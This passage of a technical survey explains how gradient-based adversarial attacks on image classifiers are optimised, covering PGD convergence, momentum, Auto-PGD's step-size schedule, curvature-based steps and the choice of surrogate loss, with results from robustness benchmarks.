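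On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver found adversarial examples that PGD missed. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns only attacks that use gradients. Croce and Hein's 2020 paper challenged it more directly. Their Auto-PGD, a first-order attack that adapts its step size, achieved higher losses on Mądry and colleagues' networks than PGD did with any of seven fixed step sizes.

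### What theory says about convergence

PGD with a fixed step size may not converge even when the loss has a single peak. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel and peaks at δ = 0.05. Sign steps of 0.1 starting from δ = 0 will alternate between 0.1 and 0 forever. Tao and colleagues make the same point about sign steps in general. This often matters less in practice because the loss tends to rise all the way to the edge of the ball, where the projection stops the pixel from moving further.

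An attacker can check how close a run has come to converging. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes a measure based on the Frank–Wolfe gap, which is the largest gain that a linear estimate of the loss still predicts within the budget. For an L∞ ball it is

c(δ) = ε‖g‖₁ − gᵀδ

The measure is never negative, and smaller values mean better convergence. It is zero when every pixel with a nonzero gradient has moved by ε in the direction that raises the loss, or when the gradient itself is zero. The attack can therefore reach a value of zero without finding the global maximum, or even a local one.

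The formula also ignores the box constraint on pixel values. In the two-pixel example, with the negative margin as the loss and ε = 0.2, the worst valid perturbation is (−0.1, −0.2). The formula gives c = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 there, because it counts the effect of further darkening a pixel that is already black. Restricting the comparison to valid images reduces c to zero.

Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that PGD converges in one simplified setting. They considered a network with one hidden layer, smooth activations, random weights and a squared-error loss, attacked within a small L2 ball. With high probability, PGD with a small enough step size η comes within a distance of order √η of a local maximum on the surface of the ball, in order 1/η² iterations. Halving the distance in this bound requires a quarter of the step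 size and 16 times as many iterations. If the step size shrinks suitably during the run, PGD converges to the maximum itself.

The proof works because the gradient is unlikely to vanish inside the ball and the surface has no saddle points where the attack could get stuck. Deng and colleagues also found that scaling down the inputs and the budget together brings the local maxima closer together. They suggest this partly explains the similar losses in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

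The theorem covers a much simpler problem than a real attack. There is no box constraint, and each step uses the raw gradient. The hidden layer must have on the order of d^(5/2) units, which is about 17 million for a 28-by-28 image if the unknown constant is 1. The weights are random, as they are before training, so the result does not extend to the trained networks that people attack.

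## Step size, momentum and curvature

PGD, as Mądry and colleagues used it, has a fixed step size, α. In an L∞ attack, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge of its range within 2ε/α iterations and stays there. At the common step size of ε/4, this takes at most 8 iterations. A pixel whose best value lies inside the range keeps overshooting that value in both directions. After the first few iterations, much of the remaining movement is this oscillation, and the loss stops rising.

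A smaller step narrows the oscillations but slows the attack. At α = ε/100, a pixel needs 200 iterations to cross its range, and the attack is more likely to end at the nearest local maximum.

Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except at extremely small step sizes, which gave no better final results. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, saw the same plateau in a small network that classifies greyscale pictures of clothing. With α = ε/4, the average loss levelled off before the 20th iteration at both budgets tested.

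The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of a fixed-step attack's strength. A run of 1,000 iterations may find few adversarial examples that a run of 50 would miss, although it takes 20 times as many queries. A flat loss curve also does not show that the attack has found the worst image within the perturbation budget. Durgule found similar average loss curves for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

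### Momentum and transfer

One remedy is to base each step on past gradients as well as the current one. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added an accumulated gradient h to the iterative sign method:

h_{k+1} = μh_k + g_k/‖g_k‖₁

x_{k+1} = x_k + α·sign(h_{k+1})

Here h starts at zero and α = ε/T for a run of T iterations. Gradients from different iterations can differ greatly in size, so the method divides each one by its L1 norm before adding it to h. With μ = 0 this is the ordinary iterative method, and with μ = 1 h is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

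Suppose one pixel's normalised gradients over four iterations are 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. Without momentum, the method brightens the pixel once and then darkens it three times. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, so the method brightens the pixel three times before darkening it. The two extra brightening steps help if the gradient's change of sign is temporary, but are wasted if it lasts.

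Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples for Inception v3 from 1,000 ImageNet images, using 10 iterations and a budget of 16/255. They then tested whether the same images transferred, meaning that they also fooled networks the attack had not used. The table gives the share of images misclassified:

| Attack | Inception v3 (attacked directly) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
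|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Iterative, no momentum | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Iterative, μ = 1 | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

The iterative method already succeeded every time on Inception v3, the network used to generate the examples, so momentum could not raise its success rate there. On the other networks, momentum roughly doubled the success rate. Without it, the iterative method transferred less well than a single FGSM step, and extra iterations made transfer even worse, whereas the success rate with momentum stayed high as iterations were added. Transfer worked best with μ close to 1.

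They explain this by suggesting that different networks have similar decision boundaries, but each also has its own small pockets of error. An attack that follows every turn of one network's gradient can end up in such a pocket, while a steadier direction carries it past. They compared this to overfitting in training. Attacking several networks at once should then also help, as training on more data does. When they averaged the logits of three networks and attacked the average with momentum, 87.9% of the images fooled the held-out Inception v3, compared with 72.1% without momentum.

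Some of the gain in transfer probably comes from momentum changing the image more, an explanation Dong and colleagues also mention. With steps of ε/T, reversals leave part of the budget unused, so a steadier direction produces a larger perturbation in L2. Consistent with this, Tao and colleagues later measured the Fréchet Inception Distance between altered images and the originals, which is larger when two sets of images look less alike. At the same L∞ budget, it was 30.3 with momentum and 11.7 without. Neither study separates this part of the gain from the rest.

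Later methods gather more gradients per step. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) also accumulates gradients from points sampled along the previous iteration's gradient direction. When Tao and colleagues transferred attacks from ResNet-34 to Inception v3, this method raised the success rate from 36.8% to 47.4%. NCS, the strongest existing method they tested, reached 62.8%, but took 288 seconds to run 10 iterations, compared with 21 seconds for ordinary momentum.

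Momentum helps much less when the attacker has full access to a robust network. In Croce and Hein's tests with 100 iterations, five restarts and α = ε/4, adding it lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 44.83% to 44.81%, and that of their MNIST network from 90.88% to 90.29%.

### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the user has to choose only the number of iterations, N. Each iteration takes an ordinary PGD step to a trial point z and then combines it with the previous move:

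z = P(x_k + α·d_k)

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}))

P is the projection onto the allowed set, and d_k is the sign of the gradient for L∞ or the normalised gradient for L2. The first iteration has no previous move to include, so it moves to z.

The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the L∞ ball. A sign step of that size from anywhere in the ball, followed by projection, puts every pixel with a nonzero gradient at one end of its allowed range. The trial point is therefore normally a corner of the allowed set. The image moves three-quarters of the way there, plus a quarter of its previous move. These large early moves let the attack explore the whole set before it settles on one region.

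At preset checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint.
2. The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. A cycle of three small increases in the loss followed by one large decrease would raise the loss in exactly 75% of iterations, and so could satisfy the first test without making overall progress.

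After halving the step size, Auto-PGD continues from the point with the highest loss found so far. A smaller step makes the search more local, so it should start from the best point available. At the end of the run, Auto-PGD also outputs the best point found, which may not be the last.

The checkpoints depend only on N. The first comes 22% of the way through the run. Each interval after that is shorter than the last by 3% of N, but never shorter than 6% of N, and Auto-PGD rounds each checkpoint up to a whole iteration. For 100 iterations this gives:

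| Checkpoint | Iterations since the last one | Rises needed to pass condition 1 | New step size, if halved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | ε |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε/2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/8 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/16 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/32 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/128 |

An example is the one-pixel loss that peaks at δ = 0.05, where sign steps of 0.1 never settle. With ε = 0.1, Auto-PGD starts with a step of 0.2 and first visits 0.1, −0.025, 0.0375, 0.1, −0.034 and 0.033. If the loss falls off equally on both sides of the peak, only every third move raises it, which makes 7 rises in the first 22 iterations. At the first checkpoint, the attack therefore halves the step and returns to 0.0375, the closest point to the peak so far. Further halvings narrow the swings around 0.05.

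Auto-PGD's checkpoints scale with the iteration budget N, so a run of 1,000 iterations keeps the step at 2ε for at least the first 220. The budget therefore affects the step sizes as well as the length of the run, unlike in fixed-step PGD. The first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run are not equivalent to a complete run of 100, because the longer run is still using its initial step size. Croce and Hein tried budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations and found that with a larger budget the loss rose more slowly but ended higher.

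### How much Auto-PGD gains, and where it loses

In a broader test, Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD on 43 networks built to resist L∞ attacks. They ran PGD with and without momentum, each at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, and gave every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. They repeated the comparison with three losses: cross-entropy, the negative margin that Carlini and Wagner popularised, and their own DLR loss, a version of the margin that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

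| Loss | Networks on which Auto-PGD did best | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum, α = ε/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| Negative margin | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

The last column shows whichever of the six versions of PGD most often gave the lowest accuracy. Auto-PGD's average accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points lower. Replacing cross-entropy with the negative margin lowered the average by about 4.5 points for either attack, so the loss mattered more than the step rule.

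Most of Auto-PGD's wins were small. With cross-entropy, it tied on two of the 32 networks and won by less than half a point on 23. Its largest win was 1.9 points and its largest loss was 6.8. But the count compares Auto-PGD with the best of six attacks on each network, and an evaluator would have to run all six to get that result from PGD.

The results for four CIFAR-10 networks show why a single fixed step size is risky. These are robust accuracies with cross-entropy, and the PGD columns are for PGD without momentum:

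| Network | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| A network from a cheaper form of adversarial training | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
| A defence that constrains the network's hidden features | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| A network from "bilateral" adversarial training | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% | 67.77% |

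The largest step overestimated the second network's robustness by more than four points, and the smallest overestimated the third's by almost 13. Without tuning, Auto-PGD beat every fixed step on the first two networks and came close to the best one on the third.

Auto-PGD did worse than PGD mainly on networks, such as the fourth, where a step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein attribute this to gradient masking. Without momentum, steps of 2ε move the image from corner to corner of the allowed set. They describe this as a kind of informed random search, which can do better than careful gradient ascent when the gradient is unreliable. Auto-PGD starts with the same step size, but its momentum pulls the image away from the corners, and it reduces the step at iteration 22 unless the loss has risen often enough. All the attacks in the table greatly overestimated the fourth network's robust accuracy.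 Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, which combines Auto-PGD with other kinds of attack, reduced the measured robust accuracy to 26.93%.

Auto-PGD's advantage does not extend to fooling networks other than the one it attacks. When Tao and colleagues attacked ResNet-34, 20.8% of Auto-PGD's images also fooled Inception v3, compared with 20.6% for the iterative sign method without momentum. Researchers mostly use Auto-PGD to test the network under attack, but they also use it in training. In 2026, Yan and colleagues used it to generate their training examples.

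### Scaling each pixel by its past gradients

Auto-PGD adjusts a single step size that all pixels share. Another approach gives each pixel its own step size. The sign step does this crudely, by dividing each pixel's gradient by its absolute value. In optimisation theory this is a poor way to scale the step, because a gradient close to zero often means that a pixel is near its best value, yet the sign step moves that pixel as far as any other.

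Tao and colleagues replace the current gradient in the denominator with an average over the run. In iteration t, pixel i moves by

(α/√t)·gᵢ/√vᵢ, where vᵢ is the average of gᵢ² over iterations 1 to t

With this change, the attack uses the AdaGrad optimiser. If a pixel's gradient is 1 in the first iteration and 0.1 in the second, the sign method moves the pixel by α both times, while AdaGrad moves it by α and then by about 0.1α.

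Their main method, AdaMI, applies the same idea to momentum. It moves along the accumulated gradient h and divides by the square root of a running average of h²:

vᵢ ← βvᵢ + (1 − β)hᵢ²

With β = 0, the average uses only the current h, so the direction is the sign of h, as in the method of Dong and colleagues. Adam averages the squares of the gradients instead of the squares of the momentum.

Both methods succeeded on every image against ResNet-34, the network under attack, so the experiment could show a difference only in transfer. Across seven other networks, AdaMI raised the success rate by 0.4 to 4.3 points, and the average rose from 27.0% to 28.9%. The same change improved NCS by 1.6 to 3.0 points. AdaGrad's gains over the iterative sign method without momentum were mostly below one point. AdaMI needed little extra computation, taking 23.8 seconds against 20.9 for ordinary momentum. But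 the comparison was close, and two things favoured AdaMI. Tao and colleagues chose β by a search that took transfer into account, and AdaMI's images differed more from the originals, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 34.6 against 30.3.

They also proved that AdaMI converges if the loss is concave, or shaped like a single dome, over the allowed set. The theorem applies to the average of all the points visited and requires a step size that shrinks as 1/√t and a momentum weight that fades over time. They argue that concavity is a reasonable assumption because the allowed set is small. However, Mądry and colleagues found dips in the loss between maxima, which contradicts this assumption because a concave function never falls between two points below the lower of its values at those points.

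*Rethinking PGD Attack* uses the raw gradient and avoids losing information when the perturbation is clipped. Suppose strong gradients push a pixel's perturbation to 0.3 when ε is 0.1. Clipping resets it to 0.1 and discards the excess, so even a weak gradient in the other direction moves the pixel immediately. The paper's method stores the unclipped total and uses the clipped version as the perturbation. The pixel then starts to move back only after opposing steps have added up to 0.2. This has much the same effect as momentum with μ = 1, except that large gradients keep their full weight.

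### Does curvature information pay off?

L-BFGS was originally appealing because it uses curvature. Momentum and per-pixel scaling approximate some of the effect of curvature information with little computation, and two newer lines of work use curvature more directly.

The first builds on the conjugate gradient method, which moves along a combination of the current gradient and the previous direction:

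direction_k = g_k + β_k·direction_{k−1}

Like momentum, the conjugate gradient method adds a multiple β_k of the previous search direction to the current negative gradient, but it recomputes β_k in every iteration from recent gradients so that a new step does not undo the progress of the last one. On the valley f = x₁² + 100x₂², with an exact line search, it reaches the minimum in two steps without forming the Hessian.

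Yamamura, Sato and colleagues turned the conjugate gradient method into an attack called Auto Conjugate Gradient in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022). On most of the robust networks they tested, it found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD in fewer iterations. A refined version in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) did better than both on 90% of 30 robust networks. Robust accuracy was about 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points lower under this version than under Auto-PGD, and 0.1 to 0.4 points lower than under the 2022 attack.

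These gains are about as large as Auto-PGD's gains over PGD, but curvature may not be the reason for them. Yamamura and colleagues chose the method because it works well in narrow valleys, but in their analysis they attributed its success to a more varied search. The 2024 refinement goes further in that direction by altering β_k when it becomes too large, which is meant to increase the distance between successive points. If accurate curvature were the main benefit, changing the coefficient that encodes it should weaken the attack.

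The second line of work uses curvature only to decide how far to go. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, needed a good step size for fast adversarial training, in which each training image gets a single attack step instead of ten or so. Let p be the sign of the gradient g. If the loss is quadratic along p, then

L(x + αp) = L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α²·pᵀHp

where H is the Hessian. If the loss curves downwards along p, it peaks at α = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). Computing H is out of the question, but after a trial step of size α the new gradient is g′ = g + αHp. Substituting this gives

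α* = α/(1 − r), where r = pᵀg′/‖g‖₁

The ratio r compares the slope along p after the step with the slope before it. If 75% of the slope remains after the step, the peak is four step lengths from the start. If the slope has not fallen, the quadratic has no peak ahead and SORA takes the largest step allowed. SORA computes only this one number from the kind of information that L-BFGS uses to build its stored pairs.

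That number requires almost no extra computation. Training already computes the first gradient to make the adversarial example, then backpropagates through the network at that example to update the weights. Continuing this backpropagation to the pixels gives g′. By then the current adversarial examples have been made, so SORA applies the result to the next batch, using a running average of r over past batches. It then draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and α*.

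In practice, Teymourian and colleagues replace the α in the formula's numerator with a constant, 0.02, and cap α* at 2ε. With ε = 8/255, the step therefore drops below the cap only when the average slope has fallen by more than about 32%. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the capped step in all but a few early batches, so its curvature estimate had almost no influence.

SORA's curvature-based step size mattered a great deal on PathMNIST, a collection of medical tissue images, where it kept changing. Single-step training can produce a network that resists only single-step attacks. Two earlier methods designed to prevent this both ended with 1.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while SORA reached 35.5%. In a separate test against ten-step PGD, removing the curvature-based step size cut SORA's robust accuracy from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw for each pixel cut it only to 45.4%. On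 a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA led the better of the two earlier methods by 1.4 points. These figures are for networks trained with SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues did not propose as an attack for evaluation.

Curvature seems to help most when an attack takes only one step, so the length of that step must be right. With 100 steps, Auto-PGD can find a suitable length by trial and error, and the remaining gains are around a point or less. The geometry of L∞ attacks also limits how much curvature can help. Where the loss keeps rising to the edge of the ball, the best value for each pixel depends only on the sign of its gradient, and an accurate second derivative would not change that value.

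None of these comparisons includes L-BFGS-B, although it is well suited to an L∞ budget, which only tightens the limits on each pixel. L-BFGS-B would have to minimise the negative loss. Wherever the loss rises at an increasing rate, the measured curvature has the wrong sign, and the algorithm discards that pair of step and gradient change. A test against Auto-PGD with the same loss and number of queries would show how often this happens and whether the remaining pairs are worth storing.

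## The objective the optimiser climbs

Misclassification switches abruptly at the decision boundary, so it has no useful gradient. Attacks therefore climb a surrogate loss, a smoother function that should rise as the model gets closer to a mistake. When Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 networks, changing the loss lowered the measured robust accuracy more than changing the step rule did.

Training has the same problem, and the usual solution is to minimise cross-entropy. With base-2 logarithms, cross-entropy is at least 1 whenever the model is wrong, so it is an upper bound on the error, and lowering it lowers the error too. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that this reasoning fails for an attacker, because raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error itself.

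An attack that maximises cross-entropy can end at a correctly classified image even when a misclassified one is within the perturbation budget. In an example with ten classes and two images within the budget, the model gives the correct class for image A a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. For image B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one other class 0.51. The cross-entropy (with natural logarithms) is 2.21 for A and 0.71 for B, so the attack ends at A, although only B is misclassified. This cannot happen with two classes, because cross-entropy then depends only on the margin.

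### Three losses and their gradients

Write p_i for the probability of class i. Cross-entropy and its gradient with respect to the image are

CE = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_k)

∇CE = Σ p_i(∇z_i − ∇z_y), summed over all i ≠ y

Every wrong class contributes a direction to the gradient, weighted by its probability. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct class.

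The logit-difference loss is the negative of the margin. Papers also call it the margin loss or the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner:

LD = max z_i − z_y, taken over all i ≠ y

∇LD = ∇z_j − ∇z_y, where j is the wrong class with the highest logit

The logit margin, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the model's confidence rises. But it depends on only one wrong class at a time.

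Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the logit difference by another difference. With z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ for the three highest logits in order,

DLR = (max z_i − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over all i ≠ y

The denominator uses the third-highest logit because the second-highest would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified image. The loss therefore needs at least three classes. While the model is still correct, write D for the denominator and r for m/D, which lies between 0 and 1. The gradient is then

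∇DLR = (1/D)·[∇z₍₂₎ − (1 − r)∇z_y − r∇z₍₃₎]

A step along it raises the runner-up's logit relative to both the correct class and the third.

### Multiplying the logits by 100

Suppose a model gives three classes the logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all three by the same positive number never changes which is highest, so the model makes the same decisions. The table shows how much weight each loss puts on the gradients of the three original logits, in standard 32-bit (single-precision) arithmetic:

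| Logits | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | −0.133, 0.117, 0.016 | −1, 1, 0 | −0.125, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 0, 2 × 10⁻⁸, 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | −10, 10, 0 | −0.125, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 500, 300, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | −100, 100, 0 | −0.125, 0.25, −0.125 |

DLR stays at −0.5 throughout, and its gradient doesn't change. The logit difference grows, but the direction of its gradient stays the same, and a sign step or a normalised step uses only that direction.

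Cross-entropy fails in two stages as the logits are scaled up. At ten times the original scale, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1. The correct logit then drops out of the gradient, and the remaining gradient only serves to raise the others. At a hundred times the scale, the second class's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero. Sign steps can cope with a tiny gradient, but here the gradient is zero, so the image doesn't move.

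A gap of about 104 between the two highest logits is enough to make the whole gradient zero in single precision, as is a gap of about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 iterations of L∞ PGD on 1,000 test images with ε = 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack was ineffective. Simply dividing the logits gave a much more accurate result.

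On the full test set, this network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. With cross-entropy as the objective, PGD reduced accuracy only to 78.94% at all three step sizes, with or without momentum, and Auto-PGD gave the same result. These seven attacks would be expected to give identical results if they barely changed the images. With the logit difference, accuracy fell to about 40%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so their claim of robustness did not depend on the failure of the cross-entropy attacks.

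DLR did worse than the logit difference on this network, even though rescaling cannot affect DLR. Without momentum, robust accuracy under DLR ranged from 57.45% with the smallest step size to 44.62% with the largest. Across all 43 networks, however, the logit difference gave robust accuracies up to 21 points higher than DLR's and at most 5 points lower. Croce and Hein preferred DLR because its failures were less severe.

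### Repairing cross-entropy

Another remedy keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits first. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, study a loss that divides all the logits by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example, all three rows become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5.

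They compared the losses using the same 100-iteration PGD attack, with momentum and a shrinking step size. These are robust accuracies for five CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, listed by training method. The AutoAttack figures come from a public leaderboard and took at least 4,900 iterations:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
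| Neural level sets (Atzmon and colleagues) | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 39.77% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.60% | 60.10% | 60.04% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| MMA | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 39.76% |

The first network is an extreme case. On ten of the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks tested at this budget, cross-entropy and the logit difference were one to three points apart. Cross-entropy did better on three of the 14 and, by less than 0.3 points, on all five MNIST networks.

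Yu and colleagues attribute the gains from rescaling to smaller floating-point errors. This explanation is convincing for the first network but less so for the rest, because rescaling also changes the balance between classes. As the top two logits approach each other, dividing by the gap between them pushes the other classes' logits further below, so near the boundary the loss behaves much like the logit difference. Yu and colleagues also derived a formula for the best scaling factor at each iteration. Using this formula lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points on every CIFAR-10 network and raised it slightly on both ImageNet networks.

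*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes switching losses during a run. It finds the logit difference the most reliable single loss on average, though cross-entropy sometimes beats it. Compared with single-loss runs, switching between these two losses lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points, and switching between cross-entropy and DLR lowered it by 1.39 points.

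### Seven objectives for the minimum-norm attack

In a penalty method, the loss also has to stay in balance with the distance term. The table compares the seven misclassification terms that Carlini and Wagner tested on 1,000 MNIST examples. It gives average L2 distances and success rates with the change of variables, one of their three ways of enforcing the box constraint. The distances cover successful attacks only. "Smoothed" means that log(1 + e^u) replaces max(u, 0):

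| Misclassification term | Easiest target | Random target |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target class | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) |
| Highest other probability minus the target's, stopping at 0 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) |
| The same, smoothed | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability, stopping at 0 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) |
| A logarithm of the target's probability | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) |
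| Highest other logit minus the target's, stopping at 0 | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| The same, smoothed | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) |

Carlini and Wagner report a factor of three between the best and worst terms. They call cross-entropy, until then the usual choice, the worst, but their own results don't support this. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, and its distances were 18% to 34% larger than the logit difference's across all targets and box methods. The factor of about three comes from the fourth term, whose distance for the easiest target was 2.6 to 3.9 times the logit difference's, depending on the box method.

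Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by the weight c. Between an image and an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. Making progress there requires a very large c, which averaged 10⁶ for the fourth term. The curve soon steepens, and they give average gradients of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million. A weight large enough for the start is then far too large later, so no single c works along the whole path. The slope of a logit difference changes little, so one c can work throughout.

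This explains why the three terms based on plain probabilities perform poorly. Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, and label the gradient figures as cross-entropy's, but it doesn't fit cross-entropy for a target class t. The weights in its gradient add up to 1 − p_t, so the gradient is strongest when the target is improbable and fades only after the attack has succeeded.

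Cross-entropy more likely produced larger distances because it keeps falling after the image has crossed the boundary. The fifth term offers some support, although its printed formula must contain a mistake, because it takes the logarithm of a negative number. The simplest correction, −log(2p_t), is cross-entropy minus a constant, yet this term's distances were within 7% of those for the logit difference. If the correction is right, something other than the logarithm made cross-entropy's distances larger, perhaps its lack of a stopping point.

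Targeting a class also keeps cross-entropy usable when the logits are rescaled. With logits of 500, 300 and 100, a targeted cross-entropy attack on the second class has weights of −100, 100 and 0, the same as the logit difference. But the software must compute the softmax and the logarithm together, because if it computes the probability first, the result rounds to zero and its logarithm is infinite.

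### Attacking each class in turn

An attack using the untargeted logit difference pushes towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even if it cannot make that class win within the perturbation budget. Suppose the correct class is "cat", with the logit for "dog" one unit lower and the logit for "truck" three units lower. Within the budget, the attacker can at best bring "dog" to within 0.2 of "cat", but could bring "truck" 0.5 above it. An attack that starts towards "dog" may never find an adversarial example classified as "truck".

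Robey and colleagues prove that running a separate attack for each wrong class finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, which maximising cross-entropy does not ensure. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximises z_j − z_y within the budget. If the largest of these maxima is positive, the input that reaches it is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. The proof assumes that the optimiser finds the global maximum for each class, which gradient methods cannot guarantee.

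*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) had already used this approach under the name MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted reduced the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks to 88.36% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10, and ranked first on the public leaderboards for both.

The number of runs grows with the number of classes, to 999 for ImageNet. Croce and Hein therefore attack only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Their targeted version of DLR is

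−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator averages the third and fourth logits because otherwise the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target was in third place.

Nine targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy than five untargeted restarts on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The difference was usually one to three points but reached 12.5 points. The targeted attack used almost twice as many iterations, which may account for some of the smaller gains. On MNIST, the targeted attack did worse on six of nine networks.

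With the right objective, the choice of optimiser may matter little. Robey and colleagues attacked nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks using RMSprop, a standard training optimiser similar to Adam, with 30 iterations per class and no restarts. The robust accuracies they measured were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's. Auto-PGD with targeted losses and 30 iterations was never more than 0.13 percentage points better than RMSprop. These networks all came from the top of a leaderboard, so the results are weak evidence about defences with unreliable gradients.

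Cross-entropy is still useful against defences that add randomness. An image that only just crosses the decision boundary may cross back when the noise changes, but cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the image has crossed. In Croce and Hein's tests, cross-entropy gave lower robust accuracy than DLR on all six randomised networks.

### Dummy classes

Even an exact objective fails if it describes the wrong decision rule. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives each of a classifier's K classes a partner dummy class, so the network has 2K logits. Training steers ordinary images mainly towards their real class and adversarial images mainly towards the corresponding dummy class. If a dummy class has the highest logit, the system outputs its real class, so a picture of a cat assigned to "dummy cat" is still classified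 as a cat.

On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61% and accuracy on unaltered images from 82.92% to 88.81%.

Suppose the logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog", 3 for "dummy cat" and 0 for "dummy dog". The usual margin for "cat" is 2 − 3 = −1, which looks like a successful attack, but the system still answers "cat". Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, give the condition for a real mistake:

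max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max z_i < 0, with the second maximum over every class except y and y + K

In the example, the left side is 3 − 1 = 2, so the attack is nowhere near success.

Their loss applies the rescaled cross-entropy to both the real class and its dummy:

α·CE(y) + (1 − α)·CE(y + K), where α = 1/(1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_{y+K})))

The weight α shifts the attack's effort towards whichever of the two classes, "cat" or "dummy cat", has the higher logit, and the constant c sets how sharply it shifts. When c matches the scale of the logits, the gradient equals that of cross-entropy with the two probabilities added together, so the attack treats the two as one class, as the defence does.

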